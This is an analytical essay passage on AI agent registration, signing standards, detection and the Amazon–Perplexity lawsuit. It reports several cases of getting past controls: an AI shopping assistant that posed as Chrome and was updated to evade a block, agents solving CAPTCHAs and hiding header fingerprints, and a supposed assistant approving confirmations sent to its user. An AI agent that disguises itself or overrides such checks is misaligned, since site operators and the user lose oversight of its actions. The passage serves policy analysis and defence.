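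The first case, *Talley v. California* (1960), concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to show the name and address of their author or printer and of their distributor. Manuel Talley handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of shops that sold goods from employers who discriminated against Black, Mexican and Asian workers. The leaflets gave an organisation's name and a post office box but not the required names, and a court fined Talley $10. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by six votes to three. The majority pointed out that persecuted groups had often depended on anonymous pamphlets, and that fear of reprisal could deter peaceful discussion. The dissenters objected that Talley had not shown that giving a name would have led to any harm. This is the problem of proof again, since someone would have had to give the name to find out whether harm followed.

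In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the reprisal was easier to see. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official warned her that leaving off her name was illegal. Five months after voters finally approved the tax, the same official reported her, and the election commission fined her $100. Nobody had accused her of writing anything false. The court ruled for McIntyre by seven votes to two. The majority noted that Ohio already prohibited false statements in election campaigns, and that the rule on names applied even to leaflets that were true.

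Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability, and that nearly every state had a similar election law. He was right that some anonymous leaflets contain lies their authors would never sign. The majority answered that a state can punish the lies. This works only if the police can find the author, so a sensible rule would keep names private by default and allow a court to order their disclosure. American courts have developed tests for deciding when to identify anonymous critics online. In New Jersey, for example, a company that wants to unmask a critic must identify the exact statements it objects to and produce evidence for its claim.

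### What a register of agents would reveal

A register that contained only names and codes would show who runs agents and how many. Once most people have an agent, this will reveal little about them, although it could still single out people who run models on their own computers. The register would reveal far more if every website also recorded the code of each agent that visited. Suppose that in one week agent 8812 reads a clinic's page on HIV tests, looks up the law on unfair dismissal and fills in a form to join a trade union. Anyone who can look up 8812 can then link this activity to its owner, who may have kept it private even from a spouse.

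Much of this information exists already. Websites store internet addresses, and the provider of an agent usually has a log of what it did. For customers of a large provider, the register would mainly make these records easier to combine and link to a named person. The change would be greater for someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company has a log of that agent's work.

Wikipedia readers decide which pages to open, but an agent looking for a cheap garden fertiliser may open fifty on its own, including one on how to make explosives from it. If the owner's name is attached to all fifty, the owner has to explain choices that software made. A cautious person might stop using an agent for anything near a sensitive subject, even if officials never look at the records.

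The people with the most to lose include patients, employees thinking of reporting their company, asylum seekers and journalists' sources. Many of them would read the pages themselves instead of using an agent, just as Romanians without a registered typewriter could still write by hand. This would take them longer, and a blind person or somebody who can't read the local language might lose access. Others would run an unregistered agent or let one use their own login. A fall in the number of registered agents would be a poor measure of the chilling effect, because it would include people who had left the register but still used agents.

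A government could improve on the earlier studies of chilling effects by collecting anonymous totals of agents' visits to health, legal and political sites for a year before announcing the register, so that people hadn't already changed their habits, as Spanish printers had. It could then introduce the duty to register in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest. If visits to the sensitive sites fell only where the duty applied, and visits to travel sites did not fall, the evidence of a chilling effect would be much stronger than if the duty had started nationwide on one date.

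Pairwise pseudonyms, which give each site a different code for the same person, would solve much of the problem. But they protect people who worry about shops, employers and thieves better than people who worry about the state. A government can still order the issuer to name the owner, so an immigrant who expects the police to demand the list has little reason to feel safer.

An issuer can use a blind signature to certify that a code belongs to a person it has checked, without seeing the code. The issuer then cannot reveal whose code it is, but nobody can trace a fraudulent agent through the issuer either. That would suit an agent that only reads public pages, where there is little to trace, but not one that moves money. A simpler option is to exempt personal agents and require identifiers only from agents that businesses and public bodies run. Fraudsters would then describe their agents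 as personal, so banks would still need to ask for more identification.

### Limited credentials and full logins

Supporters of agent identities reply that the alternative is often worse for privacy. If Kadri, the Estonian business owner, lets an agent use her login to prepare a tax return, the agent may also be able to open her medical records. A limited credential would give it access only to the firm's tax data. Such credentials could also increase lawful use by attracting some people who now avoid agents because they don't want to hand over everything.

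This is a strong argument for limited credentials but a weaker one for a register. The credential limits what the agent can see, while a register lets the government see more. Kadri can have the credential without the register, because the delegation credentials that South and colleagues designed need no central list. The difference hardly matters at the Estonian tax office, which knows who she is whenever she files a return. It would matter if a bookshop, a clinic or a newspaper began to ask for the same code.

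## How unregistered agents can be detected and refused

Requiring agents to register achieves little if unregistered ones can still book hotels and move money. Someone has to detect and refuse them, most naturally at a chokepoint, which is a place that an activity must pass through and where a few parties can check or refuse it. Disc-pressing plants were a chokepoint for pirated music until home burners let pirates make the discs themselves. Agents pass through several possible chokepoints, but none would stop every unregistered agent.

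### Five possible chokepoints

Most agents depend on a small number of model providers, the companies that run AI models for others. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined thirty prominent agents and found that most relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A model provider sees the model's inputs and outputs, knows which account is paying and can suspend it in moments. But the provider may not know who is using the account, and it has no contact with people who run downloaded models.

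Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many agents run, and can switch them off. They know which customer has which machine and how much computing power it uses, though they don't normally look at what a customer's programs are doing. The company Decodo traced about two-thirds of the world's bot traffic to the United States, Germany and the Netherlands (PPC Land, *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*). The figure reflects where the data centres are, and the bots' owners may live anywhere. Laws in a few countries could therefore reach many of these machines, but not agents running on people's own laptops.

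Large platforms, such as online shops and social networks, see every login, click and order. They can compare these with a customer's past habits and refuse a purchase that looks wrong. But they can't see what the customer told the agent to do. An agent that one shop refuses can also try a smaller shop with weaker checks. Small sites can partly make up for their weaker checks by paying a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to filter their traffic.

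Payment networks can identify the card, the shop and the amount, but usually not whether a person or a program made the payment. They can decline a payment or issue a card number with tight limits. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, cites early payment schemes as evidence that a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record can work together. However, payment networks can't detect agents that don't buy anything, including most that send spam or break into computers.

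Government services can require an official login and, if the law allows it, a credential for the agent. But someone whom the tax office wrongly refuses can't go to a competitor, so mistakes do more harm there than in a shop. Much of the traffic that burdens these services is lawful. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. The objections came from real residents, so checking agents' identities would not have reduced the workload.

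### How an agent signs a request

Websites have long relied on two weak clues to recognise automated visitors. One is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, but anyone can copy it. The other is the internet address, but on a cloud service this may reveal only the company that owns the machine, not the customer renting it.

Web Bot Auth, a standard that the IETF is preparing, adds a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose a travel company runs booking agents:

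1. The company creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. When one of its agents requests a page from a hotel's website, the agent's software signs the request with the secret key. The signature covers at least the hotel's web address, the address of the directory and the times when the signature begins and expires.
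3. The hotel's server fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The hotel then applies its own rules. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that its customers can admit an agent with a valid signature, delay it, set it a challenge or block it.

A valid signature proves only that the sender held a key listed on the travel company's website. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a customer authorised the booking. An ordinary script can use the key too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, so the signature isn't evidence that an AI model chose the action.

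A signature with only the minimum contents is also valid for any other request to the same hotel. Someone who intercepts it could reuse it until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. The company can reduce this risk by also signing the exact page address.

All the company's agents can share one directory, so a hotel can block them all by blocking the directory's address. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up a new one. Meunier and Major accept this, because their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

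Other drafts would change how much a site learns about an agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card on which an operator describes its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. This system would suit an agent that reads public pages, because the site mainly needs to avoid being overloaded.

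### How many agents declare themselves

An IETF working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. A growing number of major crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) sign their requests this way, and Cloudflare already checks the signatures. This doesn't show what share of agents' requests are signed.

The Index gives a count for agents themselves. Of the thirty that Staufer and colleagues examined, as they stood on 31 December 2025:

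- one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests
- seven had published stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that a website could check
- six used user-agent strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses
- twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI

One company advertised that its agent could browse "like a human". The researchers relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation indicates. Companies that sell agents to businesses often leave disclosure to the customer, and the count would not include those disclosures either.

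Most bots only collect pages, so statistics about bots don't show how common agents are. Cloudflare puts bots at 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026, while the security company Thales gives a figure of 53% for the year, as Fortune (2026) reports. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) presents passing the halfway mark as a milestone for "agent traffic". But agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to Human Security figures in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). A site that refused every bot would therefore mostly be refusing crawlers.

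### Recognising undeclared agents

A website may still be able to detect an agent that doesn't declare itself by checking its headers. These are short lines of information, such as the user's preferred language, that a browser sends with each request. An ordinary browser sends them in a predictable order. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested six web agents and found that their header order varied a great deal. One agent, Browser Use, broke the rules for a group of headers about a request's origin and purpose 89% of the time. Another, Skyvern, looked much more like a person.

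Developers can correct such slips once they know about them. Puzzles meant to keep bots out are also unreliable, because agents can solve them using the underlying model's reasoning, as *FP-Agent* (2026) notes.

Even an accurate detector can turn away a lot of people. Suppose a shop has a million visits a day from people and 10,000 from undeclared agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. If the shop blocks every flagged visitor, it stops 9,000 agents and 10,000 people, so more than half of those it refuses are people. It would do better to ask flagged visitors for an extra confirmation than to block them.

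### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's lawyer gives Amazon's side of the dispute in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024 Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon discovered Comet's assistant operating in the store and presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

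Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have identified its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had already told the company that its AI products would not have permission to use the store, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to avoid a label that would make the assistant easier to block.

Amazon argued that undeclared agents put customers' data at risk and might not choose the best price or delivery. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping them out. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement.

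Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from shopping on Amazon. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using such a tool.

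The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A provider whose own servers contacted Amazon might lose a similar case, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, thinks the decision could encourage developers to build agents that work through users' browsers. Websites find agents of this design the hardest to recognise.

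The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At that point the lawsuit was continuing, but no court order kept Comet's assistant out of the store.

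The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, but evidently recognised it anyway. A large company can sometimes detect an undeclared agent, at least until the developer changes the agent, as Perplexity did.

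Both disputes involve well-known companies that Amazon could contact directly, so a register would have added little. The companies disagreed about whether a shop may refuse an agent that its customer has chosen. Warner's draft bill would settle this by making large platforms admit registered agents, which would give companies like Perplexity a reason to declare their agents.

### Know Your Agent

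Loosemore assumes that a service often can't tell whether a person or an agent is in control, because an agent in the user's browser has the user's login, device and connection.

The "Know Your Agent" proposal is that a service should check any evidence an agent presents of who runs it and what its owner allowed, and keep a record. The service should also limit any action with serious consequences, whether or not an agent has declared itself.

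Suppose a pension office lets people change the bank account that receives their pension. If a declared agent asks for a change, the office checks the signature of the company that runs the agent and confirms that the pensioner's permission covers bank details and hasn't expired. It then sends a confirmation request to the pensioner's phone, waits three days before using the new account and issues a receipt that explains how to reverse the change.

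If an undeclared agent makes the same request through the pensioner's login, the office has no signature to check, but the confirmation, the delay and the receipt still apply. They also protect the pensioner if a criminal hijacks a declared agent or a person steals the password.

Confirmation is the most practical proposal for dealing with undeclared agents because it doesn't depend on detecting them. But it is useless if the agent can give it, and an assistant with access to the pensioner's phone might read the message and tap "yes". People who have to confirm twenty things a day will also stop reading what they approve, so a service should ask only about the few actions that are hard to undo.

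Limits on single actions do little to prevent harm that builds up from many small actions, such as thousands of complaints to one council. Loosemore accepts that Know Your Agent will not deal with all of this extra demand, and is unsure whether methods used for payments will work for benefits, health and housing.

### Downloaded models, users' own sessions and resold accounts

A customer refused by every commercial model provider can still use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

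The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people who use them rent machines from cloud hosts. A host could refuse customers whom the model providers had already banned, but it would need to know about the ban. From outside, an agent's computing looks much like any other use of AI.

An agent that works inside its user's own session looks to the shop like a regular customer. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider can still see what the agent is doing. After a fraud, the shop and the provider could combine what they know if the law gave them a way to do so. If the agent runs a downloaded model on the user's own hardware, no model provider or cloud host is involved, and the shop may have nothing to rely on except its limits on the action itself.

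Accounts can also change hands. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. When access is resold, the provider's records lead to whoever opened the account, who may be a reseller or the victim of a theft. A government register of principals would have the same weakness, because it would list the original account holder.

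The centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. Such practice also helps services that can't identify their attackers, since an up-to-date server resists a known attack whoever launches it.

### Who would bear the burden

If honest people register their agents and attackers don't, only the honest people bear the burden of registration, and some would bear far more of it than others. A large provider can sign requests for millions of customers with one key, but a student who builds an agent at home would have to publish a directory, protect a key and persuade the operator of each website to trust an unfamiliar address.

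An agent can also reveal more about its user than a list of visited sites would because, as Flanagan points out, it may disclose the purpose of a visit. An airline could learn that a customer has a certain medical condition and must get to a job interview without an employer finding out.

The lawsuit over Comet leaves users with another risk, because websites that can't sue an agent's developer may sue its users instead. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that people could face serious legal liability for not checking whether each site allowed their agent.

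Services can refuse unsigned requests, which gives supporters of registration a good reply to the complaint that attackers won't register. An attacker then gains nothing by staying off the register, and nobody has to track the attacker down. This works well on services that only software uses. For example, a bank that lets accounting programs fetch data can tell every company to start signing its requests by a certain date, then refuse any that are unsigned.

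An ordinary online shop that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away its human customers, because their browsers don't sign requests. It could ask customers to prove that they are human, but then everyone would have to take the test, and an agent could take over the session after its user had passed.

Attackers can also sign their requests, since Web Bot Auth requires only a web address and a key. A service that accepts every valid signature will therefore admit fraudsters. Accepting only operators it already knows would also shut out legitimate newcomers, such as students, and strengthen the position of the largest providers. A compromise is to limit unknown operators to, say, 100 requests an hour and raise the limit as they build up a good record. A fraudster could get round this with 1,000 addresses, which at $10 each would cost $10,000 and allow 100,000 requests an hour. That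 might be worth paying to copy a valuable database, so the service would still need separate limits on sensitive data and large payments.

Refusing unsigned requests does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that checks them. It also gives honest companies little reason to sign if a signature only makes their agents easier to exclude, which was Perplexity's position. A service that wants agents to declare themselves could offer them a benefit in return, such as faster access or a clear list of what they may do.
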